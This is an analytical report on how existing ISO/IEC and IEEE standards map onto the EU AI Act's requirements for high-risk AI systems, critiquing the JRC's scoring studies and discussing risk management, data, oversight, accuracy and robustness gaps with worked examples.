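All 22 documents left the same three sub-requirements unaddressed. The first was data management for high-risk systems that do not involve training a model, such as systems built on hand-written rules. This gap is real but narrow. No document scored above 0.5 on the data requirement because this was one of its two sub-requirements.

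Another uncovered point was that a provider should have only one file of technical documentation. The method counts this as a missing subject, although a provider can comply just by keeping a single file and it is hard to see what a technical standard could add.

The third concerned the proposal's requirement that providers consider whether children were likely to have access to a system or be affected by it. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), feedback on the proposal from the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, welcomed the risk management article and two other provisions as ground-breaking. None of the 22 documents had anything to support the duty to consider children. Text matching is most convincing here, because "child" was among the keywords and is a specific word. A standard on AI that never uses it probably has no clause on children, although the search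 could miss one that refers to "minors".

Technical documentation and record-keeping had the weakest coverage of the eight requirements. Three documents scored on technical documentation and two on record-keeping, none of them above 0.5. Nativi and De Nigris did not think the shortage of documentation standards was much of a problem, because an annex to the Act already lists in detail what the documentation must contain.

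The low scores on record-keeping partly result from the study's design. One of the two sub-requirements covers what biometric systems must log, but the researchers had excluded biometric standards from the sample. A general standard on logging could therefore have covered its subject completely and still scored only 0.5. But only one of the 22 documents reached even that score, so the committees still had work to do on logging. The two drafts compared with Article 12 above came later.

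### A passage counts the same whether it is a sentence or a method

This scoring rule can detect only one of the five kinds of gap, a missing subject. Any passage the experts accept as relevant scores 1, whether it is a testable requirement, a recommendation or a paragraph of background.

For example, 14 of the 22 documents score exactly 0.5 on data. They include ISO/IEC 5259-2, which sets out measures of data quality, and ISO/IEC 38507, which the study describes as a high-level advisory standard for governing bodies. An engineer checking a training set needs the data quality measures, but the scores do not help find them.

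ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 38507 and ISO/IEC 42001 all score a perfect 1 on human oversight, but Nativi and De Nigris write that these standards mostly give broad guidance. They suggest that developers may need further standards for particular uses of AI. That conclusion is sound, but it depends on reading the standards, because the scores don't show how specific the guidance is.

A standard can also score well when it protects something other than what the law protects. ISO/IEC 23894 covers risks to organisations, but it scores 0.83 on risk management because it has text on five of the six sub-requirements, including identifying and reducing risks.

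The operationalisation index also does not distinguish standards from technical reports, which collect and explain information. Document type enters the calculation only later, as one part of suitability. On the core list, ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, and ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 38507 contain only guidance. These three make up half of the core standards, and they could never give a provider a presumption of conformity, however well they matched the law. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) used stricter criteria to examine IEEE standards for the JRC.

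### Scores that do not follow from the formulas

The experts seem to have departed from the yes-or-no rule in several cases. Nativi and De Nigris found many relevant paragraphs in ISO/IEC TR 24372, an overview of computing methods for AI, but gave it zero on all eight requirements because they did not consider the content effective. They thought this was consistent with its status as a draft technical report. But ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, received the fourth-highest total, 0.64, though it was also a draft technical report and at an even earlier stage.

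ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, has the largest discrepancy. Its summary sheet lists relevant text for both sub-requirements of record-keeping, which should give a score of 1, but the results table has 0.25. Several of its other scores are also lower than the rule allows. Its published total is 0.30, but applying the rule to its summary sheet gives about 0.76, level with second place.

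The experts may well have given partial credit for passages with little detail. That would be better practice than following the published formula, but the study gives no rule for it, and other standards got full marks for text that the researchers themselves found general. If they did, the totals are not on the same scale, and the small differences between them mean little.

The table also contains an arithmetic error. The five scores for ISO/IEC TS 4213 add up to 2.41, an average of 0.48, but the table gives its total as 0.58. This moves the standard from the "low" band to "medium". Because the total feeds into the suitability index, the error may also have helped the standard into the core group. It was already the only standard whose high suitability depended on the choice of weights.

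For each standard, the researchers made a table that set the matched passages beside the sub-requirements. They left these tables out of the public version because of intellectual property rights in the standards. An outsider can therefore correct the sums but can't check the judgements behind them, such as whether a score of 1 rests on a full procedure or a passing remark.

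## Scoring standards by expert review: the IEEE study of 2023

In its second mapping, published in January 2023, the JRC replaced keyword searches with expert judgement. Soler Garrido and nine JRC colleagues reviewed the full text of eight IEEE documents. IEEE supplied the texts, most of which were drafts or not yet public. For the 2021 mapping, Nativi and De Nigris had access only to abstracts of IEEE standards. Five of the eight documents were standards, and three were suites of certification criteria, which list the evidence an assessor should ask for before certifying a system.

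### Two readers and a joint score

Two experts independently read each document and filled in a questionnaire. In the general part, they assessed how well the document covers AI, whether it applies across sectors, how mature and detailed it is, how easily a provider could show compliance, what it leaves out, and whether it fills a known gap among existing standards. In the other part, they identified which clauses address each paragraph of Articles 8 to 15 and 17, and in how much depth. The experts then met, settled their differences and produced a joint review.

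For the general criteria, the reviewers used colours. Green meant a strong match with the Act's needs and orange a partial match. Red meant a possible conflict that someone would have to fix before Europe adopted the document. For each legal requirement, they agreed on a coverage score from 0 to 1, which approximates a product:

coverage ≈ breadth × depth

A standard that addresses three quarters of an article in half the necessary detail would score 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. Under the 2021 rule it could have scored 0.75, because any relevant passage earned full marks. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable. For risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 got 0.83 in 2021 and IEEE 7000 got 0.56 in 2023, but this doesn't mean that ISO/IEC 23894 is better.

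The study publishes only the product of two ratings, which are how much of an article a standard covers and in how much detail. Of its 36 scores, 31 equal the product of two ratings in steps of a quarter, so the reviewers probably worked roughly that way. A score of 0.25 could then mean that a standard covers a whole article superficially, half of it in moderate detail, or a quarter of it thoroughly. A standard that covers the whole article superficially needs more detail, while one that covers only a quarter of it needs new clauses. Studies that reuse this method should publish both ratings.

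After the individual reviews, a different group of experts compared the three most relevant documents with related ISO/IEC work in words, without scoring them. The study doesn't calculate a total score for each document, so it avoids the odd rankings seen in 2021.

### Why stricter entry rules produced more gaps

The reviewers needed a current list of gaps to judge whether an IEEE document filled one. They relied on discussions in JTC 21's Strategic Advisory Group, which was planning the European standards. The group did not count documents without normative text, such as technical reports, or early drafts that might not be ready when the Act took effect, so there were more gaps than in 2021.

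Bias, for example, became a gap even though ISO and IEC had not withdrawn anything. ISO/IEC TR 24027 was one of the core standards of 2021, but it no longer counted because it is a technical report. The obvious replacement, ISO/IEC 12791, was still little more than an outline.

The rule on normative text makes sense for standards meant to give a presumption of conformity, but the rule on timing depends on a forecast, which turned out wrong for bias. ISO (2024) published ISO/IEC TS 12791 before IEEE finished its own bias standard, which appeared on 24 January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). Marking an early draft as "planned", with its expected date, is safer than treating its subject as missing.

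### The scores

The table gives all the published coverage scores. A dash means the reviewers did not score the requirement because the document covered it only slightly or not at all.

| Document | Risk management | Data | Transparency | Record-keeping | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | – | – | – | – |
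| P7001, transparency (draft) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003, bias (draft) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| IEEE 7010, human well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841, evaluation of deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Certification: accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Certification: transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
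| Certification: bias | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

The reviewers considered more than the scores when they picked IEEE 7000, P7001 and P7003 as the most valuable. P2841 has the highest score for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but ISO/IEC documents already covered the same topics in more technical detail. IEEE 7010 measures well-being through surveys and similar data. These data can reveal trends once many people use AI, but they are poorly suited to finding the risks of one product.

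IEEE 7000 and P7003 have the same risk management score for different reasons. IEEE 7000 covers all kinds of ethical risks but mainly in the early stages of design, while P7003 covers a system's whole life but only addresses bias.

### IEEE 7000 and the choice of values

IEEE 7000 describes how to build ethical concerns into a product. A company first explores how the product will operate and whom it will affect. It consults those people about their needs and possible harms and benefits, then ranks the values at stake, such as fairness or privacy. It turns these values into ethical requirements and the requirements into technical features that engineers can build and test. An assessor must be able to trace each requirement from the first consultation to the finished design.

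Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, IEEE 7000 concerns the product and the people it affects, which brings it closer to Article 9. It is also more prescriptive. But it mostly stops at development, whereas the Act requires a repeated process that continues through deployment and monitoring. It has little on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or hard-to-inspect models, and lacks detailed guidance on choosing controls for them and checking that they work. ISO (2022), which adopted the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, notes that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

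A company could follow every step and still address the wrong risks, because the standard leaves the choice of values largely to its users. Suppose a maker of hiring software consults recruiters and applicants, who mostly want quick decisions and clear explanations. The company ranks these values first and gives little weight to applicants with disabilities, whom the software rejects more often. The standard says that legal requirements take priority, so a careful company should catch the problem, but an assessor who checks only whether the company carried out the process would miss it. Soler Garrido and colleagues therefore wanted a detailed assessment of the ethical criteria each company uses, with priority for health, safety and fundamental rights.

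### Transparency, bias and certification

P7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, from ordinary users to accident investigators. It scored 0.75 for record-keeping, the highest score in the study. The draft covers timestamped records of inputs, outputs and decisions. It also gives guidance on recording internal events, which general logging standards lacked.

P7001 did less well on human oversight. It helps people understand a system but has little on how they can intervene or stop it. Its highest levels require explanations of individual decisions that the technology of the time could not reliably provide, though the reviewers pointed out that the Act does not require these levels. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a draft on explanation methods, stated that it was unknown for some methods whether the explanations reflected how the system had reached its decision.

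P7003 sets out how to identify the people bias might affect, trace the sources of bias, test for it and document what remains. It covers proxies, which are data that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic, as a postcode may reveal ethnic origin. The draft needed more on choosing metrics and thresholds, and on distinguishing justified from unjustified bias. Its scores understate its value because the Act addresses bias in several articles, and a standard on bias alone cannot fully cover any of them. The reviewers recommended it as a priority source despite its scores.

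The certification criteria cover almost everything but usually lack depth. The reviewers considered about half of the accountability criteria repetitive, abstract or not directly applicable to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The transparency criteria use phrases such as "be mindful of", so the result could depend heavily on the assessor. The reviewers liked the lists of evidence, which fit the Act's documentation duties, and thought a selection could help with conformity assessment.

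The accountability criteria's score of 0.56 for human oversight is hard to reconcile with the written review, in which the reviewers found no substantial depth on any requirement. If the score is breadth times depth, and breadth cannot exceed 1, depth must be at least 0.56. The study advises readers not to rely on the scores alone, and here the written review is the better guide.

### What a joint score hides

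If one expert gives a standard 0.25 and the other gives it 0.75, they may settle on 0.50. The published score looks the same as if both had chosen 0.50 from the start. The meeting is still worthwhile, because one expert may have missed a clause that the other found. But if they disagree about what the law means, a company relying on the score needs to know about the disagreement, since an authority may side with either of them.

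The remedy is to record both experts' ratings before they meet and report how often the ratings match. Suppose two experts judge whether a standard covers each of 20 requirements. Both say yes to nine and no to five. They disagree on the other six, each saying yes to three. They therefore agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each expert said yes to 12 requirements (60%) and no to eight (40%). Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of requirements. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

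κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 70% agreement is weaker than it sounds. The kappa estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 20 requirements. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

Kappa can also be misleading. If two experts assess 20 requirements, both say yes to 18, and each says yes to a different one of the other two, they agree on 90%. Yet kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. It is therefore best to publish the counts alongside kappa. For scores between 0 and 1, a weighted kappa is more suitable because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

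Soler Garrido and colleagues do not report kappa or any other measure of agreement between reviewers, and they do not publish the individual ratings needed to calculate one. Hernandez and colleagues report no such measure for their knowledge graph either. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a difference between 0.38 and 0.56 reflects the documents or the choice of reviewers.

### Later use in European standards

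JTC 21 could have used the IEEE documents, since its remit, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering standards from other relevant organisations. ISO and IEC have also adopted IEEE 7000, which should have made that standard even easier to use. So far, though, the drafts that matter most for the Act have relied on other sources.

For logging, the European draft prEN 18229-1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970, not P7001. A separate project, prEN 18229-3, now covers transparency and human oversight. A listing from the Serbian standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), dates that project to March 2026. The bibliography of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft of what became EN 18286, lists nothing from the IEEE 7000 series.

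Europe adopted both ISO/IEC documents on bias, including the technical report that the stricter rules had excluded. EVS's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) lists that report as valid from December 2023. JTC 21 is also writing its own bias standard, prEN 18283, and DIN Media lists a draft dated November 2026.

IEEE 7000 does appear in *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, a draft European standard, but only in an informative annex on related standards.

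The proposal for a European standard on risk management, in BSI's *AI Risk Management*, named ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as examples of texts to compare with Article 9. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a single normative reference, to the European logging standard, so it doesn't require IEEE 7000, though its drafters may have borrowed ideas from it. The draft addresses two of the weaknesses that the JRC found in IEEE 7000 by covering a system's whole life and by naming health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests to protect. But it specifies no acceptable levels of risk, so the provider must set its own criteria, and an assessor will have to examine those criteria as well as the process.

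## What the Joint Research Centre found missing, requirement by requirement

In May 2023, four months after its IEEE study, the JRC published a review of the standards that JTC 21 planned to use. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards on the committee's list partly covered the AI Act's requirements. The committee already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. For points that needed more attention, the researchers suggested other existing standards or additions to the planned ones.

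Holoyad's (2023) presentation on the committee's meeting that month, *SR on AI*, listed mostly projects that ran in parallel with ISO and IEC, so gaps in the international drafts also affected European standards.

The JRC published a policy brief on the same subject in October 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act. The brief gives its seven authors' views, not necessarily the Commission's. Three of the seven also co-wrote the 2023 analysis, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation of either.

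### Risk to the company and risk to the applicant

The brief's main criticism, for which it cites the 2023 analysis, is that the ISO/IEC risk standards protect organisations, whereas Article 9 of the Act is about harm to people. ISO/IEC 23894 is about an organisation's objectives, and the OECD's catalogue of AI policies quotes the standard's stated purpose for risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

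Suppose a company uses software to screen 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, and 2,000 applicants are qualified. The software passes 2,500 applicants to the recruiters, including 1,700 of the qualified ones, and wrongly rejects the other 300 qualified applicants. Half of these 300 have a long gap in their CV because of an illness. Only 200 qualified applicants have such a gap, so the software rejects three quarters of them.

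The company still has 17 qualified candidates for each job, so these errors do it almost no harm. It worries more that the software might fail for a week in the busiest season, because good candidates would then go to competitors.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual tool for ranking risks, a grid that combines likelihood with severity. The table rates each on three levels and multiplies the two.

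| Risk | Likelihood | Severity for the company | Score for the company | Severity for applicants | Score for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects qualified people who have been ill | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Software fails for a week in the busiest season | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

A company that manages risks to itself would deal with the outage first. Under Article 9, the wrongful rejections come first.

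Under ISO/IEC 23894, the company could make fair hiring one of its objectives, or count fines and lawsuits as costs. Either choice could change the ranking, but fines may have little effect, because rejected applicants rarely learn why the software rejected them. If the company expects a one-in-50 chance of a €500,000 penalty, the expected cost is only €10,000. It could also buy insurance, which would protect the company but not the applicants.

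At the webinar documented in the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), officials pointed out that risk, as ISO/IEC defines it, can also be a positive deviation from what was expected. A company could therefore weigh the hours its recruiters save against the harm to applicants.

Article 9 also sets the order in which the software's provider must respond to risks. The provider must first change the design as far as technically feasible, for example so that the software no longer counts gaps in a CV against applicants. It then adds protective measures for the remaining risk, such as having a recruiter review rejections. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Before selling the software, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

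At the webinar, Soler Garrido listed four problems with both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001: the focus on organisations, their objectives and terms, a shortage of requirements as opposed to guidance, and gaps in technical coverage. In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) similarly say that neither standard is sufficient for Article 9, citing the 2023 analysis, which one of them, Panigutti, co-wrote. They still used both standards to work out what a company's risk documentation should contain, which is a sensible use of standards that fall short of the law.

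The JRC's reading of Article 9 fits the adopted text better than it fitted the Commission's original proposal, which did not specify whose risks the article covered. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) left open whether the article mainly imposed a duty on organisations and protected individuals only indirectly. The adopted text names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

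### How much harm is acceptable

A standard with the right object must still help companies decide which risks are acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi note that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework all require users to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so. Product safety standards can describe the severity of an injury fairly well, from temporary discomfort to death. There is no such scale for discrimination or loss of privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights.

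According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard setters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to define thresholds for fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise leaves the acceptable level of infringement to the law.

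Pouget and Zuhdi want the Commission to issue guidelines or common specifications. For example, it could decide that a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups requires further investigation in job evaluation, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care. The rule would still need to specify how to measure the disparity. If one group averages 75 points out of 100 and another averages 60, the gap is 15 percent of the scale but 20 percent of the higher score, so the software would need investigation only under the second measure.

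### The ten areas

The table summarises the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards, mainly as the JRC described them in 2024. The labels in the last column come from the five kinds of gap defined earlier, not from the JRC.

| Area | What existing work offered | What was missing | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC guidance for organisations; product safety standards under other EU laws | Requirements for finding and reducing risks to people, with tests of whether the measures work | Wrong object; recommendation where a requirement is needed |
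| Data governance and quality | ISO/IEC work on data, partly aimed at organisations' objectives | Data measures tied to identified risks; criteria for choosing quality metrics; evidence for the choice | Wrong object; too little detail |
| Record-keeping | No standard named; JTC 21 had a logging project by May 2023 | A minimum set of logged items; criteria for choosing events; a tested logging plan | Missing subject |
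| Transparency | A draft ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency information | Requirements on the scope and structure of the information given to deployers | Too little detail |
| Human oversight | No standard named; the 2021 mapping had found broad ISO/IEC guidance | Requirements for selecting oversight measures and testing their effect | Too little detail |
| Accuracy | Drafts for language processing and computer vision | General requirements for justifying metrics and thresholds | Missing subject |
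| Robustness | ISO/IEC documents on some techniques for some types of system | General criteria for choosing measures and test conditions | Missing subject; too little detail |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 family for IT infrastructure; guidance on threats to AI | Requirements on AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning | Recommendation where a requirement is needed |
| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001, with some reusable clauses | A focus on the product and on the risks the Act addresses | Wrong object |
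| Conformity assessment | ISO's general toolbox for conformity assessment | Procedures adapted to AI; criteria for assessors' competence | Too little detail |

The evidence behind these rows varies in strength. For risk management, data and quality management, the brief explicitly criticises existing international work. For record-keeping and human oversight, it describes what a good standard would contain but names no existing one. Those two rows are best read as specifications for drafters, and an analyst would need to check them against actual standards before reporting a gap. The cybersecurity row summarises a subject that ENISA has examined in much more depth. Other analysts dispute how far ISO/IEC 42001 falls short on quality management.

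Technical documentation is not one of the ten areas. Nativi and De Nigris were content with the Act's own annex on it, but Golpayegani and colleagues object that the annex describes most of the items only at a high level. They cite two earlier studies of the documentation rules, which identified 20 and 50 pieces of information that a company needs to record. Part of the difference may come from how finely each study divided the text.

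### Data: a complete dataset can still be the wrong one

Most organisations already want good data for reasons such as reducing errors and duplicated work. The JRC objects that measures serving these broad objectives may miss the data problems that harm people. It expects standards to require data measures tailored to the risks the provider has identified.

In the hiring example, suppose the provider trained its software on 50,000 past applications with 99% of the fields filled in. The data would be largely complete in the ordinary sense. But if only 100 of those applications came from people with long illnesses, the software had little chance to learn how such people perform. If it learned from recruiters' past decisions, it may also have learned their prejudices, even if every decision was recorded correctly.

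Under the JRC's approach, the provider would have listed the risk of wrongly rejecting people who have been ill. The standard would then require the provider to check how well the data represent these people, choose a measure of bias, and keep evidence that the measure suits the purpose.

The brief also calls for standards that cover data throughout a system's life and account for the increasingly complex origins of data in modern systems. A provider that builds hiring software on another company's language model may never see that model's training data. A standard that only requires providers to inspect their training data would therefore give it little help. A more useful standard would specify what information to obtain from the model's developer and which tests to run on the finished system when that information is unavailable.

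### Human oversight: testing the people as well as the software

Measures for human oversight range from explanations of individual decisions to better interfaces and staff training. The JRC wants providers to test whether the measures they choose reduce risk. It does not expect a standard to prescribe the right measures for every system.

It is easy to check that an override button exists, but recruiters may still accept almost everything the software recommends, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight standards should refer to the state of research on this bias. It suggests that the gold standard could be to test a given oversight arrangement empirically, but expects lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose such a costly measure on all high-risk systems.

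In a fairly simple version of such a test, a provider might give 40 recruiters 50 applications each, with the software's verdicts, and include 10 wrongful rejections in each set. If the recruiters reverse 120 of the 400 wrongful rejections, they catch 30%. The provider would also need a comparable group to review the same applications without the verdicts. If that group accepts 280 of the same 400 applicants, or 70%, the verdicts are probably leading recruiters to reject people they would otherwise accept.

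The result may not carry over to an employer whose recruiters have two minutes per application. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes oversight as depending on the technology, the people chosen and trained for the task, and their working conditions. The provider controls the interface but usually not the workload. A standard could require the provider to report the workload and training in its test, so that employers can compare them with their own.

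### Accuracy: which errors to count

The provider of the hiring tool described above could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 89%. The tool makes the right decision on 8,900 of 10,000 applicants (1,700 qualified and 7,200 unqualified). A program that rejected everyone would score 80%, because 8,000 of the applicants are unqualified.

Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of people the software forwards who are qualified, here 1,700 of 2,500, or 68%. It matters to the employer, which pays for the time recruiters spend on unsuitable candidates. Recall is the share of qualified people whom the software forwards, here 1,700 of 2,000, or 85%, and it matters more to applicants. For qualified applicants who have been ill, recall is only 50 of 200, or 25%.

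The JRC accepts that a general standard may be unable to set metrics and thresholds for every system. Its priority is requiring providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they choose serve the Act's objectives. Under such a requirement, a provider that had identified wrongful rejection of ill applicants as a risk would have to report recall for that group. A provider that reported only overall accuracy would not comply, even if the standard set no figures.

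This is a good rule, but it still leaves the provider and the assessor to argue about whether a recall of, say, 80% for that group would be enough.

### Robustness: two medical systems, two different tests

A robust system still performs well when conditions change or someone tries to mislead it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition means little until a provider specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and under which changes.

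They compare published studies of two systems that detect disease in medical images using the same broad type of neural network. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, which are deliberate changes to an image meant to cause a wrong diagnosis, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both teams measured how well the system separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change. But testing a system with adversarial attacks doesn't show how well it handles images from another country, and testing it on images from another country doesn't show how well it resists attacks.

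Existing standards give providers limited help with this choice. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys methods for assessing neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which give mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and a planned part 3 is expected to cover adversarial attacks and changes in data. Only part 1 had become a European document when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. They criticise the series for neglecting systems other than neural networks, and cite an earlier call by Soler Garrido and colleagues for guidance on how to set acceptable thresholds in context.

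### Precise rules for every sector

Across all ten areas, the JRC wants standards that focus on products and cover them from the first idea to monitoring in use. The standards should contain clear requirements that an assessor can verify, and should fit together, because data, robustness and security affect one another. The brief also warns against a large number of requirements, especially abstract ones, which would burden companies without telling them what to do.

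Standards should also fit current technology. In 2024 the JRC found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. This problem applies across the table above. An ISO proposal for a new standard, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *New Work Item Proposal*, also found gaps on generative AI in existing ISO risk standards. It added that no standard defined who along the supply chain is responsible for which risk. The generative AI gap is plausible, even though people proposing a new standard have a reason to find gaps in the old ones, because ISO/IEC 23894 was published in February 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT was released.

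The JRC wants standards to do all this while applying, as far as possible, to every sector and type of system. Tamponi and colleagues call the goal of making standards both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition". They prefer the 2023 request in which the Commission asked for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose.

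Other product rules show how precise a standard can be when its subject is narrow. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Commission's common specifications for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These set out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed. Unlike the makers of such tests, AI developers do not all try to answer the same kind of question, and they often cannot verify a system piece by piece as engineers can with conventional software.

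Tamponi and colleagues are right that no single threshold could suit every system, but a general standard can still prescribe a procedure. For robustness, it could require a provider to list the changes its system will encounter in use, test the important ones, and set and justify in advance how much loss of performance is acceptable. The makers of both medical systems could follow that procedure.

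The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the JRC allows additional requirements for particular sectors or types of system when necessary, and Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared principles and terms. They would link these to more detailed standards for each domain and add a repository of tests that providers and standards bodies can update. A hospital supplier would get much more guidance from this than from a general standard, but someone would have to write and maintain all those documents, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish the general ones.

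### The case for international standards

International standards have advantages over purely European ones, even though the JRC's findings could suggest that Europe should write everything itself. A company that sells the same software in Europe, Japan and Canada would much rather follow one set of standards than three. Shared standards also help buyers and assessors in different countries understand each other's evidence. In its request, the European Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to contribute to global cooperation and to take account of international standards consistent with EU values.

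Adopting or adapting ISO/IEC documents should also save time. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 presented it as one way to produce standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Danish Standards' *Decoding the AI Act* states the main principle as "international first", provided that the international standards share the Act's objectives and approach and cover the same type of risks. According to the JRC, the risk management standards do not meet that condition.

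The European Commission noted at its webinar that the Act's definition of risk agrees with ISO Guide 51, which deals with safety. ISO already had a suitable concept, but the AI committee built its risk standard on ISO 31000 instead. The failure therefore does not mean that international bodies cannot write standards about harm to people.

Europeans could also have influenced the international texts earlier. According to Holoyad's slides, JTC 21 joined the work on ISO/IEC 42001 too late to have its proposed changes adopted. Supporters of global alignment can reasonably conclude that Europe should get involved sooner rather than write separate standards after the international ones are finished.

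JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). For logging, however, it combines an international standard with a European one. The difference makes sense because a timestamp can work the same way everywhere, while the rights a hiring tool must respect depend on the law.

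## Why mappings of ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act disagree

The draft of ISO/IEC 42001 got the highest total of the 22 documents in the Commission's 2021 study. Three years later the JRC, whose researchers had carried out that study, described the published standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the AI Act.

Both verdicts can be right, because a standard can touch on nearly every subject in a law and still be a poor way to comply with it. The 2021 verdict was based on whether the standard had any relevant text on each part of the law, which it did for most parts. The 2024 verdict was based on whether the standard's objectives fitted the Act.

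In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which would "therefore" become a harmonised standard, but adoption alone does not make a standard harmonised. The two bodies put the text to an enquiry for direct adoption from November 2025 to February 2026. However, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover all the Act's quality management requirements and that EN 18286 would be the harmonised standard instead.

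### What the standard contains

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain its main requirements, which cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, have the same structure.

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures a company can take to manage its AI. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, lists their subjects as policy, roles, impact assessment, life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties. Annex B gives guidance on applying the controls.

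A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore apply different controls, and an analyst has to decide whether a control that a company may omit counts as a requirement.

### Four academic comparisons

*Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) compared the unfinished standard with the proposed Act and with ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) examined how companies could combine information security management with AI management.

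*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rules apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) tries to fit ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act into one scheme.

| Comparison | Method | Unit compared | Conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golpayegani and colleagues | Described the three documents in a shared vocabulary and published the links as data | Activities | An initial comparison for others to extend |
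| Pötsch | Modelled common uses of AI with Germany's catalogue of security measures and noted what the catalogue lacked | Parts of an IT system, such as data, models and platforms | A foundation that does not cover all EU rules |
| Nannini and colleagues | Legal analysis of the Act and the draft European standards | Whom the risk threatens | "Structurally unsuited" to replace prEN 18286, the draft of EN 18286 |
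| Dhiman | Document analysis, with principles, roles, controls and evidence sorted into categories | Eight broad areas, such as data governance | Large overlap, but a certificate does not show that an AI system complies |

The result of a mapping depends heavily on the unit of comparison. A management system standard consists largely of activities such as planning, monitoring and reviewing, so a comparison by activity will find many matches. That comparison is less suited to checking whether the standard specifies how accurate a product should be or how much harm is acceptable.

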